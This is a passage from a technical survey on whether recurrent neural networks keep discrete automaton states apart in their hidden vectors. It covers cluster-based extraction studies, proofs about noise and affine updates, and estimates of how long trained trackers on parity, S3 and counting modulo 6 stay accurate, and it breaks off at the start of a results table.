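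The objection does suggest a useful check, which is to count how often vectors in one cell move to different cells on the same input symbol while the program builds an automaton. Frequent conflicts mean that the cells aren't acting as states. Some programs can't detect these conflicts. For example, Marzouk describes a breadth-first method that starts from the network's initial hidden state, tries every input symbol, and continues only from cells it hasn't visited before. Each cell's transitions then depend only on the first vector to reach it, so the program always returns a deterministic automaton, even for a chaotic network. Programs that sample random strings do encounter conflicts, but they usually resolve them by majority, as described earlier. An extracted automaton is better evidence about the network if the researcher also reports the number of conflicts.

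Kolen conceded that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will discard the network. It does matter for centroids, because their usefulness depends on how the network continues to behave.

### Groups that exist before training

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004) showed in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks with small random weights group their hidden vectors by the most recent inputs even before training. Small recurrent weights reduce the influence of older inputs at every step, so two sequences with the same ending lead to nearly the same vector.

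A network with one hidden number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the update is h ← 0.3h + x, where x is +1 for the input 1 and −1 for the input 0. In a long run, the last two inputs determine which of four ranges h is in:

| Last two inputs | Range of h |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.17 to 1.43 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 1, 0 | −0.83 to −0.57 |
| 0, 0 | −1.43 to −1.17 |

A clustering algorithm would easily find these four groups, and an extraction program would turn them into a tidy automaton. The groups are useless for parity, since each contains equal numbers of even and odd sequences. But if the symbolic state depends only on the last two inputs, the groups match it perfectly before training.

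The first grammar that Cleeremans and colleagues used is of this kind, because the last two letters of a legal string always determine the node. For example, an X after T or S leads to one node, while an X after P or another X leads to a different one. The separation between vectors for different nodes is therefore weak evidence of learning. The trained network also placed strings ending in VV and XS in the same large group, which is stronger evidence. An untrained network of the kind Tiňo and colleagues describe would tend to keep these strings apart, because their last letters differ.

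Tiňo and colleagues recommended comparing a trained network with models extracted from the same network before training. For symbolic states, this means running the untrained network on the same strings and grouping its hidden vectors into the same number of clusters. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of learning. Even without the comparison, parity and S3 are somewhat safer tests of learning, because no fixed number of recent inputs determines their states.

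### Separability and clusters in 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues tested the match between clusters and states on a much larger scale. They used 59 languages, 54 of them from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. The other five came from earlier research and included one that requires tracking the parity of each of its two symbols. For each language, they trained tanh networks, LSTMs, GRUs (which have two gates) and networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. Three sizes of each type and two runs per size gave 1,416 networks. They trained the networks on 50,000 words of up to 15 symbols and analysed the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy in a separate test.

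Logistic regression separated the symbolic states without error in 91% of these networks, and linear discriminant analysis did so in 74%. K-means, which receives no labels, needed many more clusters than there were states. The table gives the number of clusters as a multiple of n, the number of states in the smallest automaton. Ambiguity is the size-weighted score introduced earlier, which is 0 when no cluster mixes states.

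| Number of clusters | Networks with zero ambiguity | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| n | 4% | 0.40 |
| 2n | 15% | 0.20 |
| 4n | 32% | 0.07 |
| 6n | 47% | 0.03 |
| 8n | 58% | 0.02 |

Zero ambiguity is a strict criterion, since a network fails it if even one of about 10,000 vectors is misplaced. Most of the remaining networks came close, as the low averages show, but the worst still had an ambiguity of 0.67 with 8n clusters. Muškardin and colleagues concluded that clusters mostly correspond to automaton states if the researcher chooses a suitable algorithm and settings, but that safety-critical applications can't rely on this alone.

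#### Why separability is the weaker result

Logistic regression does better partly because it has the labels and can fit its boundaries to them, even where groups touch. Separation is also easier in high dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, flat boundaries can divide d + 1 points in any way, provided no lower-dimensional flat space contains them all. The smallest networks in the study had one hidden unit for every transition of the automaton. If such a network forms one tight cluster per transition, a linear classifier can typically separate the clusters under any assignment of clusters to states, even a meaningless one. Perfect separation therefore shows that vectors of different states don't mix, but the vectors of one state may still be far apart or close to those of another.

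#### Several clusters for one state

K-means may need so many clusters because it cuts long groups into pieces, or because the network holds one state in several separate groups. A second experiment supports the latter explanation, at least for networks that start with one cluster for each combination of state and input symbol. Muškardin and colleagues added noise to the weights of their hand-built tanh networks, which start this way, then retrained them and analysed the 95 that reached 100% accuracy. K-means with n clusters almost always mixed states, but with 8n clusters it kept them separate in 90 of the 95 networks.

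DBSCAN, which doesn't split long groups, found an average of about 25 clusters in the retrained networks at its default radius, and at most 61. The random automata in this experiment had an average of 30 transitions and at most 60, so there was roughly one cluster per transition. Retraining restored perfect accuracy without merging the clusters into one per state. At the same radius, DBSCAN found about 200 clusters in the networks trained from ordinary random weights. Starting weights therefore seem to affect the final geometry, although the two sets of networks also differed in accuracy.

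The extra clusters need not be a defect. When no cluster mixed states, the automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted were larger than necessary, but minimization reduced them to the correct ones. Several clusters therefore behaved as copies of one state, with the same outputs and equivalent transitions. This partly answers Kolen's objection, because the clusters passed a test of their behavior as well as their location.

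Duplicate clusters for the same state complicate the use of centroids, as the earlier example with two clusters per state showed. Errors that merge two clusters cause wrong answers if the clusters represent different states, but do no harm if they represent the same one.

#### Differences between architectures

GRUs had the lowest ambiguity. Both linear methods separated the states perfectly in 88% of them, and the ambiguity of k-means with 8n clusters never exceeded 0.034 in these networks. ReLU networks had the highest average ambiguity, even with logistic regression. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that this is because ReLU values have no upper limit, whereas tanh values can settle close to −1 and 1.

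Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, had already found clusters in gated networks. They used t-SNE to project 400 hidden vectors from each network onto a plane and counted about 9 groups in a GRU, 9 in an LSTM and 11 in a minimal gated unit, which has a single gate. t-SNE places similar vectors near each other but distorts larger distances, so the plots show that there are groups, but not how far apart they are. When they extracted automata, the minimal gated unit needed fewer clusters than networks with no gate, two gates or three. Muškardin and colleagues did not test minimal gated units, so the two studies don't yield a common ranking.

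#### Accuracy and ambiguity

Muškardin and colleagues also tracked ambiguity during training and found that it fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. These curves are the closest the study comes to a control with untrained networks. Clusters based only on recent inputs would have been there from the start, so the curves show that much of the match between clusters and states developed during training. Better clusters may not have caused the higher accuracy, however, because the same weight changes could have improved both.

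A full comparison with untrained networks would still be useful, because random automata often lose the effect of their early inputs. Once a sequence of symbols leads to the same state from every starting state, earlier inputs no longer affect the result. Recent inputs then carry much of the information about the state, and an untrained network might capture some of that information.

### Compression after perfect accuracy

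If a network holds one state in several groups, further training may bring them together. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found evidence of this in tanh networks with 100 hidden units. They trained the networks on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple languages over the letters a and b, using strings of 100 letters. The networks reached perfect accuracy on strings of 200 letters within one or two passes through the training data, but training continued for about 20 more passes.

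Their extraction method starts with a tree that has one node for every prefix of the sample strings. For the string *ab*, the prefixes are the empty string, *a* and *ab*. Each node stores the network's hidden vector at that point and its decision to accept or reject. The program merges two nodes if their decisions agree and their vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can process strings that were not in the sample. A final step minimizes the automaton.

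With 300 sample strings of ten letters, the method found the correct automaton for six of the languages in every run and for the seventh in three of five runs. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six, but its automaton for the seventh had a single state and was right only 57% of the time. Merging pairs of vectors doesn't require knowing the number of states in advance, but the result depends on the similarity threshold. A loose threshold merged too many nodes for the language in which *ab* repeats any number of times, leaving an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold produced many redundant states, which minimization then removed.

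Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and 20 training passes on a language that requires counting modulo 3. Its accuracy was perfect both times, but the method needed far fewer sample strings to recover the automaton from the later version. For six of the seven languages, the number of states left after merging, before minimization, gradually fell as training continued past 100% accuracy, with occasional sharp increases. Because the similarity threshold stayed the same, the fall means that more of the hidden vectors had come to point in nearly the same direction.

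Merrill and Tsilivis offer explanations that they call speculative. The weights grew during training, and larger weights push tanh units towards −1 and 1. In the limit, every unit takes one of these two values, so the network has finitely many possible hidden vectors and is an automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe have since developed a mathematical theory of how states merge during training.

This result qualifies what Cleeremans and colleagues found in 1989. Networks with spare units may keep information about the path at first, but discard some of it if training continues long enough. However, cosine similarity measures only direction, and a count of merged states doesn't show whether the remaining groups moved farther apart. The sample strings were also only 10 letters long, a tenth of the training length, so they can't show whether the vectors that had come together would still be together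 after 1,000 steps.

### Discrete behaviour around a single fixed point

A network can form compact groups without having a stable resting place for each state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to turn random input into output sequences with the same statistics as those of hidden Markov models with two to five states. A hidden Markov model moves between discrete states at random, and at each step produces an output with probabilities that depend on its current state. The networks they analysed in detail had 150 hidden units and received 100 random numbers at every step.

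When Torre and colleagues switched off the input, the network moved to the same fixed point from every start they tried, rather than to a separate fixed point for each state. A fixed point here is a hidden vector that stays where it is when there is no input. With random input, the hidden state circulated around closed orbits, which grew with the variance of the input.

The hidden state moved along these orbits at varying speeds. Torre and colleagues classified locations by how many steps passed, on average, before the most likely output changed. In the slow regions this took more than 8 steps, and small disturbances mostly shrank. The hidden state left these regions through what they call kick-zones, where the change took between 2 and 8 steps and disturbances grew in a few directions. It then crossed to the next slow region in a fast transition, where the output changed in fewer than 2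 steps. Copies of a hidden state in a slow region took different paths when given different random inputs, but the inputs made little difference once a transition had begun.

In a network that imitated a two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the switching to two sets of three units, which become active as the hidden state leaves a slow region. When they silenced these units, the hidden state stayed in its region. When they doubled the units' activity, the hidden state overshot the next region. Changing units outside this circuit didn't prevent switching. These interventions are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the picture of the orbits alone, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect.

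A clustering algorithm applied to these networks would probably find dense groups in the slow regions, where the hidden state spends most of its time. The groups would correspond to different output probabilities, but without the random input they would all collapse to one point. The number of slow regions also doesn't have to match the number of states. When the model was a chain of up to five states, the networks didn't add slow regions for the extra states. They reproduced the finer steps in the output probabilities by aligning the readout with the orbit.

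The difference from parity is partly due to the task. A hidden Markov model leaves its states at random, and the network had to match only the statistics of the output. A parity tracker has to stay in the same state until the next 1 arrives. The study shows that dense groups are not enough to establish that a network has stable states. Because the tasks differ, it doesn't show that parity networks lack them.

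### What short runs can't show

Most of these studies collected hidden vectors from short strings. Muškardin and colleagues trained networks on words of at most 15 symbols and commented only briefly on longer ones. They write that if a network remains accurate over 100 to 200 symbols, the ambiguity of its clusters stays constant. This is encouraging, since such sequences are about 7 to 13 times as long as the longest training words. But the finding covers only networks that remain accurate, so it doesn't show how many do, or what the clusters look like shortly before a network fails.

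Ambiguity can also stay constant while the margin between groups shrinks, because the score ignores distance. Suppose the two groups of a parity network move from 1 and −1 to 0.3 and −0.3. If every hidden value stays within 0.1 of its group's centre, ambiguity is 0 throughout. It rises only when the groups begin to mix, and by then the network may already be giving wrong answers.

Even a complete set of vectors from strings within the training length may not reveal whether errors accumulate. For example, take the earlier affine and tanh parity trackers, with 0.001 subtracted at every step. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the affine tracker's values stay within 0.015 of 1 or −1, and the tanh tracker's stay even closer to its resting places. Logistic regression and k-means separate the states perfectly in both, and extraction yields the same two-state automaton. But only the tanh tracker keeps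 the correct state through a long run of 0s.

An automaton extracted from short strings can therefore be more reliable than the network it came from. Muškardin and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2018) in which rules extracted from second-order networks classified long sequences more accurately than the networks did. We would expect this if the clusters captured the right transitions on short strings and the hidden states drifted away from the clusters on longer ones.

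## Mathematical results on how long separation can last

Whether hidden states drift away from their clusters on long sequences depends on the update rule. A construction from 1996 proves that networks of steep sigmoid units can be built so that the states don't drift at all. For affine updates, a theorem from 2026 shows that the network cannot correct errors that point from one symbolic state towards another. Trained networks meet the assumptions behind both results only approximately.

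### Automata built from steep sigmoid units

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes how to turn any finite automaton into a recurrent network. The network has one unit for each of the automaton's n states, plus one that signals whether to accept the string. Every unit takes values between 0 and 1. The unit for the current state should be near 1 and the units for the other states near 0.

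The network is second-order, so each weight belongs to a combination of a current unit, an input symbol and a next unit. If the automaton moves from state j to state i on a symbol, the corresponding weight is +H. A weight of −H switches unit j off, unless the automaton stays in j. Every unit has a bias of −H/2, and most other weights are 0. The only choice left is the size of H. If the signals that reach a unit add up to x, its next value is

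h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2)).

This S-shaped curve is steepest at x = 1/2, where its slope is H/4. If H is 4 or less, applying the curve repeatedly pulls every value to 1/2, so the distinction between on and off disappears. If H is above 4, there are two stable resting values with an unstable one between them. With H = 8, the stable values are about 0.02 and 0.98, and each step shrinks a small error near either one to about a sixth of its size.

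Inactive units are never exactly 0, so when several feed the same unit, their small signals add up. With H = 8, a unit that should be off stays off if two inactive units feed it, but with four, the low resting value no longer exists. Omlin and Giles therefore analysed the worst case, in which every inactive unit feeds every other. They proved that the states stay apart on strings of any length if H is large enough for both resting values to exist, the low value is below roughly 1/(2n), and the high value exceeds 1/2 by slightly more than the low value.

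Most automata are far from this worst case. The H an automaton needs depends on the largest number of states that lead to the same state on the same symbol. That number is 1 for parity and S3, since every input only rearranges the states. When Omlin and Giles built a network from a random automaton with 100 states and ran it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols, its accuracy rose steeply for H between 5 and 6, and it made no errors above 6.3. In other experiments, an H of about 6 was enough for random automata of any size, although automata in which many states lead to one state needed a larger H.

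Omlin and Giles proved that a network with continuous hidden states can track a discrete state indefinitely, given suitable weights set by hand. The proof gives no reason to expect that training will find such weights. Omlin and Giles took up the problem because networks trained on automata often deteriorated on long strings.

### What robust tracking requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what all networks that robustly track an automaton's state must have in common. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online textbook on recurrent networks, every such network has separate closed regions in hidden space, one for each state of the automaton. Each region has a non-empty interior, which means it contains a small ball and can't be just a point or a curve. The regions need interiors because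 noise can move the hidden state a little in any direction, and the network has to continue correctly from wherever it lands.

The textbook adds a condition that a researcher can check. For every state and input symbol, the update must map the state's whole region into the next state's region. To withstand noise, the mapped points must also stay some distance from the next region's boundary.

The tanh parity tracker from the beginning passes this test. Let "even" be all values of at least 0.38 and "odd" all values of at most −0.38. On the input 0, the update takes 0.38 to about 0.81 and larger values to higher ones, so an error of up to 0.43 leaves the value inside the region. The tracker therefore never loses the state, even with an error of 0.43 in the worst direction at every step. The affine tracker fails for errors of any size. On the input 0 it leaves h unchanged, so errors in either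 direction can add up and push h out of any region except the whole number line, and a region that large leaves no room for the other state.

Casey's condition is about regions, which need not be compact groups around a centroid. One region can contain several clusters, as in the networks that Muškardin and colleagues studied, or be shaped so that its mean lies outside it. Robust tracking therefore guarantees a margin between states, but not a low ratio of spread to separation.

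Casey also concluded from this work that networks with noise in their hidden state can perform only finite-state computations. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired a technical flaw in the original proof. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen (1996) proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce a broad class of analog machines to the power of finite automata. They also showed that such machines can still recognize every regular language, meaning every language a finite automaton can recognize, provided the noise never exceeds some small limit. The machines can therefore still compute parity and S3 under that condition.

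### Noise without an upper limit

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an error of any size will eventually occur, though large errors are rare. *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* (Maass and Sontag, 1999) proves that networks with such noise can't recognize many regular languages. These include the set of strings that begin with 0, even though recognizing them requires remembering only one bit.

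Their conference paper, *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, describes exactly which languages remain. A language remains if and only if there is a number r such that, for every string of at least r symbols, the last r symbols alone determine whether the string belongs to the language. Parity does not meet this condition either, because changing the first symbol of a string longer than r symbols changes the answer but leaves the last r symbols the same.

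The proof shows that the network forgets at a minimum rate. From any hidden state, the noise has some chance of carrying the network anywhere in a common region. Each step therefore behaves as if, with some fixed probability c, the network threw away its hidden state and drew a new one at random. Take two different histories followed by the same t symbols. The probabilities that the network accepts the two strings can differ by at most

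(1 − c)^t.

A network that is right at least 90% of the time must accept strings in the language with probability at least 0.9 and other strings with probability at most 0.1, so it has to maintain a difference of at least 0.8. It can do so for at most 22 steps if c is 0.01, and for at most about 223,000 steps if c is one in a million.

The result covers tanh networks and others, so under Gaussian noise no recurrent network with a bounded hidden space keeps its states apart forever. This may hardly matter in practice, because steep units can make c extremely small, and rounding errors in a computer are bounded, unlike Gaussian noise. Maass and Sontag also require one fixed level of reliability on strings of every length, which is far stricter than requiring correct answers for a thousand or even a million steps.

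### Why stable storage is hard to learn

State-dependent updates can hold a state firmly, but they can be hard to train. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) traced this difficulty to the stability of the held state.

Bengio and colleagues started with a single tanh unit that has a feedback weight w. If w is above 1, the unit has a positive and a negative resting value, so the sign of its value can store one bit. Inputs below a critical size can't change the sign however long they continue, and the critical size grows with w. They remark that this robustness "essentially depends on the nonlinearity", since a stable linear system has only one resting point. The remark anticipates the later theorem on affine updates.

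They then gave a general condition for stable storage. Suppose the update multiplies small errors by at most λ < 1 everywhere within a distance d of the network's undisturbed path. Then disturbances of up to (1 − λ)d per step can never push the hidden state farther than d from the path, because the update shrinks an error of size d to at most λd, and the new disturbance raises it to at most λd + (1 − λ)d = d. Where the update stretches distances instead, even a small disturbance may grow until the network is in the wrong state.

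The same multipliers determine how well the network can learn. Gradient descent depends on how much a small change in an early hidden state would affect a later one. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* describes this effect as the product of the slopes of all the steps in between, or of their matrices of derivatives when there are many units. In the tanh parity tracker, each slope near a resting place is about 0.03 in size, so after ten steps the product is below 10⁻¹⁵ and the training signal has effectively vanished. In the affine tracker, every slope is +1 or −1, which preserves the training signal at full strength but also preserves errors in the hidden state.

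Bengio and colleagues tested this on the single unit. They trained w and the first three inputs to make the unit remember one bit until the end of a 20-step sequence of noisy inputs. Training seldom succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. When they fixed the noise level and lengthened the sequences, success became very rare.

This difficulty arises when gradient descent has to learn from a distant target, and parity can be trained without one. Chung and colleagues gave their networks the correct state at every step and began with sequences of two symbols. A network can then learn each transition from an immediate error, and once its hidden states settle near fixed locations, the same transitions work on longer sequences.

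### The affine neutrality theorem

Affine updates avoid the vanishing gradient, but they lose the ability to correct errors. Chung and colleagues prove this for any input sequence that brings every symbolic state back to where it began. Two 1s do this in parity, and two identical swaps do it in S3. The return map F_s is the combined update over such a sequence s. Because affine updates combine into an affine update, it has the form

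F_s(h) = A_s h + b_s.

Let c_g be the reference representation of state g, and let U be the symbolic subspace, which here consists of all combinations of the differences c_g − c_{g′}. The theorem assumes that different states have different references and that the network preserves all of them exactly. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since s leaves every state unchanged, A_s c_g + b_s = c_g for every g.
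2. Subtracting this equation for g′ from the one for g removes b_s, so A_s(c_g − c_{g′}) = c_g − c_{g′}.
3. Every vector u in U is a combination of such differences, and A_s is linear, so A_s u = u. On the symbolic subspace, A_s is the identity.
4. If the hidden state starts with an error δ in U, then F_s(c_g + δ) = A_s c_g + b_s + A_s δ = c_g + δ. The error returns unchanged.

In the three-number tracker for S3, the references are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, so the entries of each reference average 2. The entries of a difference between two references add up to 0, which makes U a plane in the three-dimensional hidden space. Without disturbing any reference, an affine update can remove only errors that shift all three entries by the same amount, by pulling their average back towards 2. These errors don't affect a nearest-reference decoder, because adding the same amount to all three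 entries never changes which reference is closest.

The theorem concerns complete return sequences, so a single step might still shrink an error if a later one enlarged it again. In tasks like parity and S3, steps have little freedom to do this, because repeating any input enough times returns every state to itself. The input's matrix also maps U into itself, because it turns differences between references into other such differences. Some power of the matrix is therefore the identity on U, so all of its eigenvalues there have size 1, and no input can steadily shrink errors in any direction that separates states.

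This argument doesn't apply to a state-dependent update, because step 2 assumes that the same matrix A_s acts at every reference. A nonlinear return map can leave each reference in place and still have slopes below 1 around all of them, as the tanh tracker does. Some nonlinear functions don't do this in practice.

#### Moving references

The assumption of fixed references is easy to overlook. If the affine parity tracker multiplies h by 1.1 or −1.1 instead of 1 or −1, with an error of up to 0.001 added at every step, the two states move apart exponentially. An error added at step 50 then grows at the same rate as the separation, but the separation is already more than 100 times its original size by then. All the errors together never exceed about 1% of the distance from 0, so the sign of h remains correct.

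This tracker is affine and keeps the states distinct without correcting errors. It fails when h exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, which happens after about 930 steps if h starts at 1. A network whose hidden states grow can therefore outlast one with fixed references for a while, and a test of 500 steps might not reveal the difference.

#### Stacked layers

The proof also applies to one layer at a time. In a network with two affine layers, the multipliers of the second layer can depend on the output of the first, so the joint update of both hidden states is no longer affine. Chung and colleagues describe an S3 tracker of this kind, which they take from Shakerinava and colleagues. The first layer holds +1 or −1, depending on whether the arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps away from the start. The second layer holds a point on a circle. Whenever the three objects are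 cycled, it turns the point by 120°, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the value in the first layer.

Stacking layers doesn't by itself correct errors, because the first layer receives nothing back from the second. A constant error in the first layer can even become a growing error in the second. If the first layer holds 0.9 instead of 1, the second turns the point by 108° instead of 120°. After five such turns in a row, the point is 60° off, which is halfway to the wrong state. A steep nonlinear function between the layers could round 0.9 back to 1 before the second layer uses it, but the first layer would still hold 0.9.

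### Several hidden states for one symbol

Trained networks often keep one symbolic state in several places, so a theorem about single reference points could miss them. Chung and colleagues extend it by replacing each reference with a distribution of hidden vectors that all stand for state g. The return map may move vectors around within the distribution as long as the distribution as a whole stays the same. Let m_g be its mean. An affine map sends the mean of a distribution to the mean of the result, so

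F_s(m_g) = m_g.

The means replace the references, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The return map is the identity on the subspace spanned by the differences between the means.

This version does not cover the case where two symbolic states have the same mean. Suppose a network represents "even" by (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "odd" by (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so their difference is zero and spans no direction, and the argument places no limit on what the return map does to errors.

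If each symbolic state has only finitely many hidden vectors, repeating the return sequence closes the gap in the proof. The return map permutes a finite set of points, so enough repetitions bring every point back to where it started. The repeated sequence is itself a return sequence, and it fixes each of the four points in the example. The original proof then applies to the difference between any two of them, including two that share a symbolic state. An error along any of these differences comes back unchanged after enough repetitions.

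The extension doesn't cover hidden vectors that the network passes through only once, such as those near the start of a rollout before it settles into its recurring ones. During that phase, an affine update can shrink errors in directions that matter later, but it can't do so once the hidden states recur.

### Estimating how long an affine tracker lasts

A trained network only approximates an exact solution. Chung and colleagues write its return map as the exact map plus a small residual error. Let e(t) be the part of the hidden state's error that lies in U after t passes through the return sequence, and let η_t be the part of the new residual that lies in U. The exact map keeps the old error and the residual adds to it:

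e(t + 1) = e(t) + η_t, and therefore e(t) = e(0) + η_0 + η_1 + … + η_{t−1}.

If the residuals have a steady average η̄, the error grows by that amount on every pass. In readout space, it grows by ‖W_out η̄‖. The ratio q reaches a threshold τ when the accumulated error equals τ times the separation M, which gives

crossing time ≈ τM / ‖W_out η̄‖.

The crossing time is the threshold times the separation, divided by the drift per pass. When the return sequence is a single input that leaves the discrete state unchanged, such as a 0 in parity, each pass is one step.

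With the threshold at 1/2, a separation of 2 and a drift of 0.002 per step, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 / 0.002 = 500 steps. If six states are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighboring states are only 1 apart, so the estimate falls to 250 steps at the same drift.

Errors that vary at random take much longer to build up, because they partly cancel. If the errors are independent and normally distributed in one dimension, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.002, their sum after t steps has a standard deviation of 0.002√t. The average size of the sum is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that. With M = 2, the average size reaches 1 after (π/2) × 500² steps, or about 390,000. Accuracy declines earlier, since a tenth of the rollouts are already across the border between the states at step 152,000.

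| States | Separation M | Error at each step | Estimated crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.002, always in the same direction | 500 |
| 6, on a circle | 1 | 0.002, always in the same direction | 250 |
| 2 | 2 | random, standard deviation 0.002 | about 390,000 |

Halving a steady drift doubles the crossing time, and halving random errors quadruples it. The theorem rules out error correction but doesn't limit how long a network can stay accurate. An affine tracker with M = 2 needs only a drift below 0.001 per step to stay below the threshold for 1,000 steps. The theorem is therefore consistent with the results of Chung and colleagues, who trained some affine models that remained accurate up to 1,000 steps, the longest length tested.

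The estimate is hard to apply to a trained network in advance, partly because errors outside U can cause errors inside it. Take a tracker with two hidden numbers whose references are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). On the input 0, it adds a tenth of the second number to the first and then halves the second. Both references stay in place, as the theorem requires. But an error of 0.2 in the second number adds 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.005 and so on to the first. The error in the second number shrinks toward zero, leaving a permanent error of 0.04 in the first. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't constrain this part of the return map and that the drift can't be recovered from a trained model. They test the estimate only through its observable consequences.

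### Drift that all rollouts share

The derivation sets the spread R(t) equal to the accumulated error e(t), but only e(t) is measured from a fixed reference. As the earlier example of shared drift showed, q doesn't measure error that all rollouts share.

If every step in a long run of 0s adds 0.002 to h in every rollout of the affine parity tracker, the "odd" values reach the readout's border at 0 after 500 steps, as the estimate predicts, but q stays at 0.

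R grows only when rollouts of the same state drift differently. If half of the rollouts for each state gain 0.002 per step and the other half lose 0.002, the centroids stay at 1 and −1, R grows by 0.002 per step, and q reaches 1/2 at step 500, as predicted. To predict when q reaches 1/2, the formula should therefore take drift to be the average distance between a rollout's drift and the mean drift of its group.

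Such differences most obviously come from different inputs, but random inputs also tend to average out a steady error. If an error subtracts 0.002 from h in the affine parity tracker at every step, the errors add up during a run of 0s, and h falls from 1 to 0 in 500 steps. Each 1 reverses the sign of the error accumulated so far, so later errors sometimes add to it and sometimes cancel it. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps, and q reaches 1/2 after about 390,000 steps, just as it does with random errors.

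Many of the errors that don't average out are common to all rollouts. For example, a tracker might count modulo 3 by turning a point on a circle, but turn it by 120.1° instead of 120° for each unit it counts. If the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the point gets ahead by 0.1° per step on average. After 600 steps it is 60° ahead, halfway to the next state, and a fixed readout begins to fail. The rollouts differ from one another by only about 2° by then, so q is still below 0.02.

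Chung and colleagues describe q as growing linearly in some trained affine models on random inputs, a pattern that neither of these simple flaws would produce. In such models, the update may be enlarging earlier differences between rollouts, or the separation may be shrinking at the same time. The formula is still useful because it tracks the size of the errors relative to the separation, which is what matters, but the growth of R has to be measured.

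### Separation as the number of states grows

The crossing time is proportional to M, so anything that crowds the centroids together shortens it. Chung and colleagues derive an upper limit on M from the volume that the centroids have to share. Let |G| be the number of states, B the largest distance between a centroid and the mean of all centroids in readout space, and r the number of dimensions that the centroids span. Draw a ball of radius M/2 around each centroid. The balls can't overlap, since no two centroids are closer than M, and all of them fit inside one large ball of radius B + M/2. The volume of a ball in r dimensions is proportional to the r-th power of its radius, so

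|G| · (M/2)^r ≤ (B + M/2)^r,

and taking the r-th root and solving for M gives

M ≤ 2B / (|G|^{1/r} − 1).

For k states spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the true separation is 2 sin(π/k). The next table compares this separation with the limit and gives the crossing time for a drift of 0.002 per step that differs between rollouts.

| States on the circle | True separation | Upper limit on M | Crossing time |
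|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 500 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.73 | 433 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 250 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 129 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 65 |

The limit is exact for two states, which always lie on a line, and loose for more than two. It shows that crowding is unavoidable if the number of dimensions and the overall size stay fixed, but both can change. Omlin and Giles's network gives every state its own unit, so its ideal hidden vectors are √2 apart however many states there are. A network can also spread its centroids over a larger region, although this helps only if its errors don't grow in proportion. Tasks with more states therefore don't necessarily have shorter horizons, as Chung and colleagues point out.

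Parity is the most forgiving case. On a circle, two states can each tolerate an error of up to 90° before a nearest-centroid decoder confuses them, compared with 30° for six states. Parity is also unusually easy for an affine update to carry out. For any two distinct references c_even and c_odd, the update

h ← −h + c_even + c_odd

swaps them exactly, whatever their positions in hidden space. As in the one-number tracker, an error only changes sign, which does no harm while it stays within the wide margin.

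Chung and colleagues checked for this behaviour by measuring the largest factor by which short return sequences multiply errors in U. On parity, the median factor was close to 1 in two affine models that reached 1,000 steps, so these models carried their errors along without correcting them. A factor below 1 would have been harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the network corrects errors or that its centroids are collapsing together. Long accurate runs on parity are therefore weak evidence of error correction. Tasks with more states, such as S3 or counting modulo 6, are a stricter test.

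## Measurements of separation beyond the training length

How long a trained network keeps its states apart depends on how fast its errors build up, which the theorem on affine updates doesn't predict. Chung and colleagues tested networks trained on sequences of at most 60 symbols. They measured how long the networks stayed accurate on longer sequences, and how the spread and separation of the hidden states changed along the way.

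### How long trained networks stay accurate

The tasks were parity, S3 and counting modulo 6. For each combination of task, model and depth (one or two recurrent layers), Chung and colleagues trained 81 networks, covering three state sizes, three learning rates, three learning-rate schedules and three random seeds. Training began with two-symbol sequences. The sequence length doubled whenever accuracy on new sequences stayed at 95% or more for five epochs, until the length reached 60.

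Each network was then tested on 2,000 new sequences at every multiple of 100 symbols up to 1,000. Its max-passing length is the longest length at which its accuracy was still at least 90%. A network that learned to handle 60 symbols but failed every test on longer sequences scores 60.

Seven of the nine models have affine updates. Mamba multiplies each hidden number by a factor between 0 and 1, and Negative Mamba also allows factors down to −1. Mamba-3 uses complex factors that rotate and shrink the hidden numbers, while AUSSM (the adaptive unitary state-space model) only rotates them. Simple AUSSM is a reduced version of AUSSM. The Linear RNN applies the same full matrix at every step, and the Token-gated RNN adds gates that depend only on the current input. The other two models are state-dependent. They are a tanh network and the State-gated RNN, whose gates depend on both the current input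 and the hidden state.

The table gives the best result among the 81 networks, for one layer and then for two. A dash means no network completed training.

| Model | Update | Parity | Modulo 6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
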